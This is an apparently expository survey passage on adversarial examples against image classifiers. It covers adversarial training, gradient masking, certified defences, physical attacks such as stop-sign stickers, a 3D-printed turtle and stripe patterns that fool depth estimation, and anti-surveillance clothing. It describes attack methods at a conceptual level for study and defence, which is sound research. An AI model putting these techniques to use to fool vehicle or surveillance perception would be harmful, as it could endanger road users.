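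The results for image classifiers are mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that makes the network label a truck as a car also raises the score for "ship" and lowers the one for "horse". They tested whether the overlaps between classes predict such side effects. With a two-dimensional layer the correlation was 0.89, but the network was only 58.7% accurate. With ten dimensions, one for each class, the correlation fell to 0.16. Without a narrow layer it was 0.14 under light regularisation and rose to 0.79 only when heavy regularisation had confined the network's activity to about six dimensions. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are highly vulnerable, so overlap between classes in the last layer can't be the main reason. Superposition in earlier layers might be, but Stevinson and colleagues leave most of that question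 to future work. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but has not been shown to be necessary.

### Which accounts make the problem unavoidable

Most of these explanations are compatible because they explain different things. Linearity explains how tiny changes to an input add up to a large change in the output. Non-robust features explain why training makes a network sensitive to certain directions, and why other networks share that sensitivity. Superposition describes how the sensitivity may arise inside the network, and overfitting adds bugs specific to one network. However, the claim that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets doesn't fit the evidence that wrong answers occur in continuous stretches, and overfitting can't be the whole cause if a network can learn real classes from perturbations.

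The accounts differ more in what would have to change for adversarial examples to disappear.

| Account | What would have to change |
|---|---|
| Linearity | training would have to find functions that stay nearly flat around each image |
| Boundary tilting and other overfitting | regularisation, cleaner labels or more data would have to prevent it |
| Non-robust features | training would have to penalise their use |
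| Spread-out data | nothing would help while the classifier still makes some errors |
| Large confident regions | training would have to shrink them |
| Superposition | networks would need more neurons or fewer features |

Only the argument from spread-out data implies that adversarial examples are unavoidable, and photographs don't satisfy its main assumption. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with enough hidden units can in principle approximate any function, including one that resists small perturbations. Human vision also suggests that a system can recognise objects without being this fragile.

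A solution may still involve a trade-off. In the example with features A and B, a classifier that uses both is 98.7% accurate, while one that uses only the robust feature is 84% accurate. This loss isn't inevitable, because Ilyas and colleagues also describe data on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training doesn't find that classifier. If superposition is the main cause, Gorton and Lewis expect a different trade-off that can't be avoided. Superposition lets a small network compute what would otherwise require a much larger one, so a robust network would have to be bigger or represent fewer features.

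## Whether networks can be made robust

Most explanations of adversarial examples allow for a network that has none, and researchers have tried to build one since 2014. RobustBench, the public ranking of defended networks, counts more than 3,000 papers on the subject and states that it is still unclear which approaches work and which only appear to.

The usual measure of robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers cannot check every perturbation, so they attack each image and count those the network still labels correctly, which gives only an upper bound. For example, Reznik and colleagues list a defended ImageNet network, a ResNet-101, with 46.5% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack and 42.2% under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 42.2%.

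### Training on the worst case

Training on adversarial examples is the oldest defence that still works. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it in 2014 on the maxout network that had misclassified 89.4% of FGSM-altered digits. They averaged the loss on each ordinary image with the loss on a version altered by one FGSM step, which they recomputed as the network's weights changed. The error rate on FGSM-altered digits fell to 17.9%.

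Training on FGSM examples made networks more robust, but only against FGSM. FGSM changes every input value by the full budget, so it produces only examples at the corners of the permitted region. A network can learn to classify these correctly and still be wrong elsewhere in the region. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget overfit to them, did poorly on ordinary images and had no resistance to PGD, which takes many small steps. The problem is milder with small budgets, because the loss is then close enough to linear that one step finds much the same examples as PGD.

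Their repair was to state the goal first and derive the training method from it. They wanted weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: the average over images of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's. If the inner loss is small for an image, then no permitted perturbation fools the network on it. Adversarial training approximates the solution as follows:

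1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network's current weights, starting from a random point within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images, keeping the original labels.
4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.
5. Repeat with the next batch, computing new perturbations each time.

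Step 3 ignores the fact that the worst perturbation changes when the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the perturbation maximizes it exactly. At the maximum, no small permitted change to δ raises the loss, so to a first approximation only the change in the weights matters. A ReLU network attacked with PGD meets neither condition, but in practice the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

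On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the defended network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. Perturbations computed on that ordinary network reduced the defended network's accuracy only to 86.0%, but perturbations from a second defended network reduced it to 64.2%.

Network size also mattered, because a boundary that keeps a whole box around each image on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the images themselves. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task well with ordinary training.

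### The best results so far

Most of the robustness that Mądry and colleagues reported held up under later attacks. RobustBench lists their CIFAR-10 network at 44.04% robust accuracy, less than two percentage points below their own figure. Such a small drop is rare for a defence of that period. Nearly all the progress since has come from using the same method, adversarial training, with more data and larger networks.

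More data helps because adversarial training overfits badly. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that robust accuracy on test images can start to fall while the training loss is still improving. The most effective remedy has been to add millions of artificial images from a diffusion model, a program that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues report that a vision transformer trained only on CIFAR-10 images had 56.9% accuracy under PGD. When it was trained on a mixture of images that was nine-tenths artificial, its accuracy under PGD rose to 73.8%, and its clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%.

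Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used 300 million artificial images to train the network that ranks first on RobustBench (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). All results in the table were measured with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (RobustBench) | 94.78% | 0.0% |
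| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 95.13% | 72.03% |

Huang and colleagues used a smaller transformer than the one that gave Wu and colleagues their best result. They added a second training goal that pulls the classifier's internal features towards those of a diffusion model. On the same network and the same artificial images, adding this goal raised clean accuracy by 0.8 points and robust accuracy by 0.7.

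ImageNet is harder, and researchers usually halve the allowed perturbation to 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a leading network with 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% under AutoAttack. The 2026 method of Huang and colleagues reaches 76.30% and 56.42% with a mid-sized convolutional network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, got the highest figure by scaling up. They trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images and reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with one-step attacks, and switched to full-sized images and three-step attacks only at the end.

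### How far scale can go

Adversarial training is expensive, since every training step includes an attack. With the usual ten attack steps, Bartoldson and colleagues put the cost at about nine times that of ordinary training. They wanted to know whether enough computing power would eventually solve CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

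loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The second and third terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is what remains when both are infinite. Further terms account for the quality of the artificial images.

The fit implied that earlier record-holders had used networks too large for their training data. A network less than a third the size of the previous best then beat it by about a point with the same training compute. Extrapolating the fit suggests that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect data. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times the compute of the study's largest run, so the exact number deserves little trust. The forecast of slow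 growth is better supported, since Wu and colleagues beat the 2024 record by only 1.3 points using a large transformer and 10,000 passes of training.

One possible reason the forecast puts perfect accuracy out of reach is that people also mislabel some of the altered images. Three members of Bartoldson's team labelled the altered versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had beaten their best network, and got about 64% right. If people would label the other 7,371 altered images correctly, average human accuracy is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

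They judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of these, most of the raters made the same mistake as the network. This is evidence that a budget of 8 levels can change what a CIFAR-10 picture shows, and it is more direct than the evidence from earlier work. It fits the finding of Gaziv and colleagues that perturbations computed from robust networks also influence people.

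Three raters from the research team are a weak basis for a human benchmark. Some of the images were also hard to begin with, since the raters mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions too. Invalid images do not explain most of the network's failures. With all 727 removed, its robust accuracy rises to 79.49%, while the human estimate rises to 96.46%.

### Defences that hide the gradient

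Many other defences looked better than adversarial training until researchers attacked them properly. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the network receives it. Small changes to a pixel usually don't change its rounded value, so the input gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then can't use the gradient to find adversarial examples, even though they still exist. This is called gradient masking, and it also made defensive distillation appear more robust than it was.

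An attacker can get round a defence that relies on rounding by applying the rounding when computing the network's output but ignoring it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to follow. If a defence uses random noise or cropping instead, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defences from that year's ICLR conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks defeated six completely and one in part. Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. But in 2020 Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry examined thirteen published defences, most of which came with adaptive tests, and broke all thirteen.

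The RobustBench ranking includes several of these cases. Four CIFAR-10 defences with clean accuracies of 89% to 94% have robust accuracies of 1.35% or less. Another defence, built on an existing adversarially trained network, scored 71.28% against AutoAttack, but adding perturbations computed on the original network lowered this to 64.20%. Gradient masking is the likely reason when perturbations from another network work better than a white-box attack on the network itself.

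In a more recent case, an added component appeared to improve robustness until the attack was adapted to it. The second entry in the ranking adds an operator called MeanSparse, which flattens small variations in a network's internal features, to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. Robust accuracy appeared to rise from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that replaced the operator with a smoother stand-in when computing gradients reduced it to 73.10%, so there is no sign that the addition helped. On another network, the operator appeared to raise the score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack cut it to 68.94%. The ImageNet leader in Bunzel's comparison also uses MeanSparse, and the comparison uses AutoAttack scores, so the leader's 62.12% may be too high.

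Robustness is hard to establish partly because one counterexample refutes the claim that no permitted perturbation works. The people who design a defence usually also design the attack that tests it, and they have little reason to keep improving that attack once it fails. A benchmark can't fully replace their tests, because an adaptive attack is by definition made for one defence. RobustBench deals with this by welcoming outside attacks and excluding defences that use randomness or run an optimisation on each input. Huang and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have often broken such defences. One such defence, cleaning each image with a diffusion model before classifying it, is slow as well as vulnerable.

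Rejecting suspicious inputs has not worked any better. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A detector is itself a classifier, so an attacker who knows about it can add its score to the attack's loss function and fool the detector and the original network at once.

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argued in 2025 that evaluation is becoming even harder. Success is easy to define when a norm budget limits how much an attacker can change a small image. Researchers now study systems with no agreed limit on what the attacker may change and no simple test of whether an output is wrong, so when an attack fails, they may be unable to tell whether the defence is good or the attack was weak.

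AI agents may reduce the work of testing defences. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark, gives an agent the code of published defences and asks it to produce adversarial examples that defeat them. Early agents broke most of the simplified defences written as exercises but only a minority of the real ones, whose research code is much messier. Coding agents have improved a great deal since, so these results probably understate what they can do now.

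### Certificates from random noise

A certificate replaces the search for adversarial examples with a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the label a network gives an image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are labeled correctly and have a certificate, and it is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, is the method that scales best to large networks. It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier, which adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image, runs f on many noisy copies, and returns the most frequent label. Suppose f labels noisy copies of an image x "cat" with probability at least p, and an attacker shifts x by δ. The question is how long δ can be with the smoothed classifier still guaranteed to return "cat".

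1. The shift moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, while the region that f labels "cat" stays where it is.
2. Points further along the direction of δ become more likely, and points behind become less likely. The "cat" region that loses most from the shift therefore contains everything up to some distance along δ and nothing beyond it. Its boundary is flat and at right angles to δ.
3. Along any one direction the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. For this region to have probability p, its boundary must lie σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
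4. After the shift, the boundary is closer by ‖δ‖₂, and the probability of "cat" is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).
5. "Cat" must win as long as this exceeds one half, which means as long as ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Any other "cat" region with the same probability loses less of it, so the guarantee holds regardless of how f works internally. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius R is 1.16. The radius falls to 0.64 at p = 0.9 and to zero at p = 0.5.

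The program can only estimate p from samples, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Establishing p ≥ 0.99 with 99.9% confidence takes at least 688 noisy copies, even if they all get the same label. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the largest radius the program can certify is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example. More noise gives larger radii but also hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls.

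On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.5. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a ready-made diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. These results are impressive for a proof, but the radius is small. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph, changes each colour value by about a third of a grey level. The perturbations that made a network classify photographs as ostriches in 2013 were about five times as large.

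### Certificates from the network itself

Other certificates work through the network's own arithmetic. The simplest method carries a range of possible values through each layer. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, and two hidden units:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The label is correct if h₁ − h₂ is positive. With a budget of 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. Then h₁ is at least 0.7 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so h₁ − h₂ is at least 0.2, which certifies that the label is correct for every input in these ranges.

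With a budget of 0.2, the same calculation gives h₁ ≥ 0.5 and h₂ ≤ 0.7, so the lower bound on the output is −0.2 and the certificate fails. The label is still safe, because the output's true minimum is 0.2. The calculation combined a low x₁ in the first unit with a high x₁ in the second, which can't happen at once. This kind of error builds up from layer to layer, and in a deep network with ordinary training it soon makes the bounds useless.

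Exact methods remove the slack in the bounds by treating each ReLU as either on or off and checking the cases separately. With k undecided units there can be 2ᵏ cases, so the computation required can grow very quickly with network size. The alternative is to train the network so that simple bounds are tight. RobustBench includes one older example on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. The true robust accuracy on those test images must lie between these two figures, a range of 0.4 points. It is not known this precisely for any adversarially trained network in the ranking. But the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

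Lipschitz-bounded networks use the 2014 paper's idea of bounding how much a change in the input can change the output. That paper's bound for AlexNet was far too large to be useful, but designers now build layers that cannot lengthen any vector, for instance by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal, so the bound for the whole network is 1. If the correct class leads by 1 in the logits, no perturbation with an L2 size below 1/√2, or about 0.71, can change the label. Checking this takes one ordinary run of the network and no sampling. However, because the network can't stretch distances, it has trouble giving very different scores to similar-looking images of different classes. Huang and colleagues write that certified defences are often either slow to run or less robust under actual attack than adversarially trained networks.

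### Changes outside the budget

A certificate covers only changes within its radius, as measured by its norm. Shifting a picture sideways by a pixel or sticking a patch on it falls outside every radius mentioned so far.

Converting an L2 guarantee into an L∞ guarantee doesn't help much. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the common L∞ budget, produces a change with an L2 size of 1.74. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 would cover that change only if at least 99.975% of the noisy copies got the same label. For a 224 × 224 photograph and a budget of 4/255, the L2 size is about 6.1, and smoothing with the same noise would fall far short of covering it even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label.

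Adversarial training has a similar limit. Huang and colleagues' convolutional ImageNet network, trained against L∞ perturbations, keeps 56.42% accuracy at its training budget of 4/255. Its accuracy is lower, at 47.64%, against perturbations with an L2 size of 2.0, even though this is only a third of the L2 size the L∞ budget allows, because the attacker can concentrate the change on fewer values. Mądry and colleagues saw accuracy on MNIST drop sharply once the L∞ budget slightly exceeded the one used in training.

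### The price in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks usually do worse on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The average loss in clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and far fewer images of each. About half of these comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Among exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 was 14 points.

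The loss of accuracy looks worse in comparison with the best ordinary networks. The record accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.5%, so the 95.76% reached by Wu and colleagues means more than eight times as many mistakes on unaltered images.

Some theorists hold that making a network robust inherently reduces its accuracy, and Bunzel cites an analysis by Tsipras and colleagues to that effect. The two-feature example in the last section shows the same trade-off, since a classifier that gives up a fragile but informative feature must lose accuracy. The argument is sound for data of that kind, but the evidence on whether photographs are like that is mixed.

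A trade-off between robust and clean accuracy appears when the network and data are held fixed. Wang, Li and colleagues compared one attack step with three in the final stage of their training on ImageNet. Using three steps raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%. But more data, larger networks and better features have repeatedly raised both. Since 2017, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by 31 points, and the clean accuracy of the networks that achieved it has risen by more than 8. At least part of the trade-off therefore reflects a shortage of data and capacity, though some of it may be permanent.

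### What a defended network still gets wrong

The third premise of the argument against trusting a model's output is that no known defence eliminates adversarial examples while keeping the network usefully accurate. Accuracy on unaltered images is now good enough for many purposes, at 95.76% on CIFAR-10. But the same network fails on a quarter of the images under attack, and the best ImageNet network fails on 29% when perturbations are limited to half the size.

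An average of 75% also overstates the defence's strength when the attacker can choose the picture. If failures were independent, an attacker with ten suitable photographs would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one that works. This assumes the attacker knows the weights and will accept any wrong label. An attacker who needs a specific label, or has only an undefended surrogate to work with, would succeed much less often.

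Adversarial training has come close to making networks robust to the barely visible changes that first drew attention to the subject, but only for very small pictures. When an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 2 levels out of 255, the CIFAR-10 network of Huang and colleagues keeps 91.74% accuracy, only 3.4 points below its accuracy on unaltered images. Their convolutional network for ImageNet loses nearly 9 points under the same limit. Networks are still vulnerable when the changes are larger or the images are realistic photographs.

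## Whether the attacks work on deployed systems

In most tests of defended networks, a program passes the altered image directly to the network with every pixel unchanged, but deployed systems rarely work this way. The argument against trusting a model's output assumes that, in the real world, the perturbation still works when it reaches the network, and that the system acts on the wrong answer in a way that benefits the attacker enough to justify the effort.

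When an attacker uploads a file, only resizing and compression can spoil the adversarial pattern. Much more can spoil it when the target is a car or a street camera, because the attacker has to make a physical object and wait for a camera they don't control to photograph it. A printer can't reproduce every colour, and it blurs fine detail. Sunlight, shadow and headlights change the brightness of the whole pattern. The camera then adds noise, corrects the colours and compresses the image.

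Fine-grained noise fades especially quickly with distance. Suppose a perturbation alternates between +8 and −8 grey levels from one pixel to the next, like a chessboard. At twice the distance, each 2 × 2 block of the pattern falls on a single sensor pixel, and the positive and negative changes cancel out. A blotch 50 pixels wide shrinks to 25 but keeps its colour. Physical attacks therefore tend to use large, bold shapes, which people can see.

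### Printed photographs, a turtle and a stop sign

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed ordinary and altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the prints with a phone, and ran the new photographs through Inception v3. The network mislabelled about two thirds of the photographed prints altered by one FGSM step of at most 16 grey levels per pixel, and roughly a fifth of the unaltered ones. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) reproduces one example, in which the network labels a washing machine "safe". Perturbations built up over many small steps are stronger than FGSM's single step on unprinted images, but they survived printing less well.

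In the earlier tests with printed images, the phone was close to each print, and a program cropped and straightened every photograph. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth objected that a car approaches a sign and records it from many distances and angles. They photographed altered stop signs this way and found that networks classified most of the pictures correctly. A perturbation that worked at one distance usually failed at another, so they concluded that there was no need to worry about adversarial examples in self-driving cars.

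Within days, researchers answered by making the changes of view part of the attack. Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok called the method expectation over transformation. Let t be a random change of view, such as a rotation, a change of distance or dimmer light. The attacker solves

maximise over δ: the average over t of log P(target label | t(x + δ))

while keeping the average distance between t(x + δ) and t(x) below a budget. The program approximates the average by sampling:

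1. Draw a batch of random views.
2. Apply each one to the current altered object, by simulation.
3. Compute the input gradient for every simulated picture and average the gradients.
4. Take a small step in the averaged direction, and repeat with new views.

A pattern that helps in only one view adds little to the average, so the search ends up with patterns that work in most views. These patterns usually require a larger perturbation.

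For a solid object, x is the texture on its surface, and each t renders the object from a random viewpoint against a random background. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a texture computed to make Inception v3 label it "rifle", and took 100 photographs of it from different angles. The network labelled 82 of them "rifle", gave 16 another wrong label and labelled 2 correctly. The attack worked less often on a baseball textured to be labelled "espresso", which got that label in 59 photographs.

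Eykholt and colleagues applied similar ideas to road signs. They restricted the perturbation to a few black and white rectangles, which they could cut out and stick on a real stop sign, and penalised colours that a printer can't produce. A classifier of American road signs labelled the altered sign "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph from a stationary test, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from video filmed in a car driving towards it. The car only carried the camera, and the researchers later ran the footage, already cropped to the sign, through their own small network. The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe* therefore overstates the result when it describes the test as convincing a self-driving car.

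Cropping matters because a car first has to find the sign in the scene. Lu and colleagues soon showed that two standard object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, still recognised the stickered sign. Eykholt's group then designed stickers against one detector, which missed the stop sign in 63.5% of outdoor frames. The same stickers fooled a different detector in only 18.9%.

### Four cars on a rooftop

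By 2018, attackers could use printed patterns to fool a network they knew when the camera was in a moving car. But cars on sale run software that outsiders can't inspect. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system on the road, and called this the first successful physical attack on such a product.

A broader test was less favourable to the attacker. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four recent car models from leading brands. The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs from detectors, used two publicly available detectors to compute patches for each attack, and stuck the patches on stop signs and 25 mph signs. They then drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure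 in bright afternoon sun. Not every car recognises both kinds of sign, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, each run three times.

Twenty-eight combinations failed every time. The other two succeeded every time, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when they transferred their attacks to unfamiliar models. Academic results were also a poor guide to which attack would work:

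| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (Eykholt's group) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Part of the explanation is that some cars' software is designed to store a sign and its location until the car passes that point. Wang and colleagues discovered this when they showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and drove on. Three of the four car models still displayed the sign at the right place.

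Hiding a sign is much harder when the software remembers signs it has already recognised. Suppose a car has ten chances to recognise a stop sign and a sticker defeats each with 90% probability. Averaged over frames, the attack succeeds 90% of the time, but the sign stays hidden only if the car misses it all ten times. If the chances are independent, the probability of that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. (Successive frames resemble each other, so the real figure would be higher.) The same memory helps an attacker who uses fake signs. Again assuming independence, a fake sign that the software accepts on only 10% of its chances would register at least once 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues rescored published hiding attacks to account for the memory, some that had looked 50% to 90% effective fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

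Memory can't be the full explanation, though. The car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, and the one car that the stickers fooled had memory. Ordinary failure to transfer probably explains much of the result. The slow speed may also have helped the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres before the sign, compared with less than 5 seconds at 25 mph, so a car in traffic has fewer chances to recognise the sign.

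Tests on larger collections of images gave similar results. *REAP* (2023) digitally placed patches on more than 14,000 photographed traffic signs, adjusting each patch for the sign's angle and lighting. Patches appeared to be a smaller threat than people had believed, and success in cruder simulations did not predict success under these conditions. *APRICOT*, a set of over 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, suggests that keeping a patch effective in uncontrolled settings is very hard, but that a patch can still produce the false detection its designer chose.

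### Stripes and distance

Cars and robots also have to judge how far away things are, and many do it with two cameras side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two pictures, and the nearer it is, the larger the shift. If the cameras are B metres apart, the focal length is f pixels and the shift is d pixels, then

distance = f × B / d

The software matches each patch in the left-hand picture to the most similar patch in the right-hand one and measures the shift between them. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a shift of 30 pixels means a distance of 10 metres.

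Stripes disrupt the matching because they look alike. *DepthVanish* (2025) states formally that if a pattern repeats every s pixels, a shift of d + s fits about as well as a shift of d. With stripes 10 pixels apart, shifts of 20, 30 and 40 pixels all match, so the object could be 15, 10 or 7.5 metres away.

In September 2026, a team led by Sara Rampazzi reported that this weakness affects both traditional matching algorithms and AI models, across a range of sensors (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, the system behind it judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Other patterns can make an obstacle appear farther away.

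The pattern doesn't have to cover the whole scene, but repetition alone may not be enough. *DepthVanish* tested a patch with a plainly repeating pattern 7 metres from the cameras, and the software estimated 7.1 metres, so its attack also optimises the spacing within the patch. The Florida announcement gives no success rates, so it is better evidence that such attacks are possible on real equipment than of how reliable they are.

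The error also affects traditional algorithms that don't use neural networks, so the fragility of neural networks doesn't fully explain these results. A striped fence can cause the same error with no attacker present, which is why Rampazzi calls it a safety problem.

### Clothes that hide people from cameras

Some people build physical attacks to protect their privacy. Bill Swearingen, a security professional, spent a year on noRecognition, a project that designs patterns for clothes and cars. His program generates a pattern, tests it against software that detects people, faces or vehicles, and adjusts the pattern if the software still finds its target. TechSpot reports that the program has run about 31 million tests and produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried.

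In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen explains that he can beat any one of the 11 models, but that a pattern that beats one often fails on others. He is still looking for a single pattern that works on many. Customers need such a pattern because a person wearing one shirt through a city passes cameras from several makers.

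The tests were also digital. An unofficial summary, hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), reports that simulated garments covering the whole body hid the wearer from a detector taken from a real surveillance camera in 148 of 240 trials, or 61.7%. The scoring sensibly subtracts the effect of a plain black garment of the same size, because any large piece of cloth hides part of a body. Real cloth folds and stretches as the wearer walks, and at 50 metres the camera loses the fine detail. In *Project noRecognition*, Paganini (2026) calls the gap between simulation and real-world use significant.

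The first public trial took place in August 2026 at Def Con, a security conference in Las Vegas. The team covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock, which sells licence-plate readers. Swearingen said that they had "proved it was effective", but a single drive-past reported by the designer is weak evidence. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2026) warned the same week that there is no reason to trust such products without serious testing, and that even a tested garment may stop working when the software changes, with no way for the wearer to know.

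Other garments have done better in informal tests. A reviewer for the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* walked past a popular home security camera undetected while wearing clothes from two makers, though a pair of special glasses failed. In 404 Media's *This Digital Camouflage Shirt Confuses AI Powered Surveillance Cameras*, the label "PERSON" disappears whenever the reporter holds up the shirt. Each of these tests used a single model in good conditions.

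In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested physical disguises on people walking through a control gate. They found that digital perturbation attacks work well but do not capture the complexity of live face recognition.

### Whether an attacker would bother

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow, Andersen and Dahl argued that the small-perturbation threat model rarely matches a real attacker, who could, for example, simply knock over a stop sign. The model fits only when the attacker has to start from a particular input and can't change it noticeably. They looked for a convincing real case and found none. A spammer can write a new message from scratch, and a malware author can change anything as long as the program still runs. The criticism carries some weight coming from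 Goodfellow, who had done as much as anyone to popularise small perturbations.

An attacker may not have to alter a picture at all. If a filter wrongly passes 1% of forbidden pictures and its errors are independent, an attacker who uploads 300 different ones has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Robustness to changes within a norm bound does not prevent this, and it makes the problem worse if it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures.

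Apruzzese and colleagues, several of them from industry, made a related argument from real attacks in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023). They examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector that compares how web pages look. The criminals had blurred, cropped or covered company logos, and nothing suggested that they had computed a perturbation. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that criminals evade machine learning, but they object that research usually measures an attack by the size of the perturbation, while a criminal cares about money and time and has to get past a whole system of which the model is only one part.

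In 2020, researchers at McAfee used a strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera system in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85, and the car began to accelerate under cruise control. A newer version of the camera did not misread the sign.

One reply to these criticisms is that a small budget tests the weakest attacker. Anyone who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a network that fails within 8 grey levels also fails against an attacker with more freedom. This justifies using small perturbations to expose weaknesses, but a network that passes the test is not necessarily secure, because a real attacker may make larger changes. Gilmer and colleagues were mainly objecting to defences whose claims of security rested on such tests.

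Criminals use simple tricks only while those tricks work. Image spammers have already changed their methods several times as filters improved, and evading malware detectors and content filters is profitable enough for this to continue there too. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan and colleagues, 2019) examines adversarial examples made for profit, in the form of pornography advertisements on Chinese social media that sellers had altered with noise, blurring and covered areas to get past automatic filters. The sellers had no reason to make the changes invisible, since customers only had to recognise the picture.

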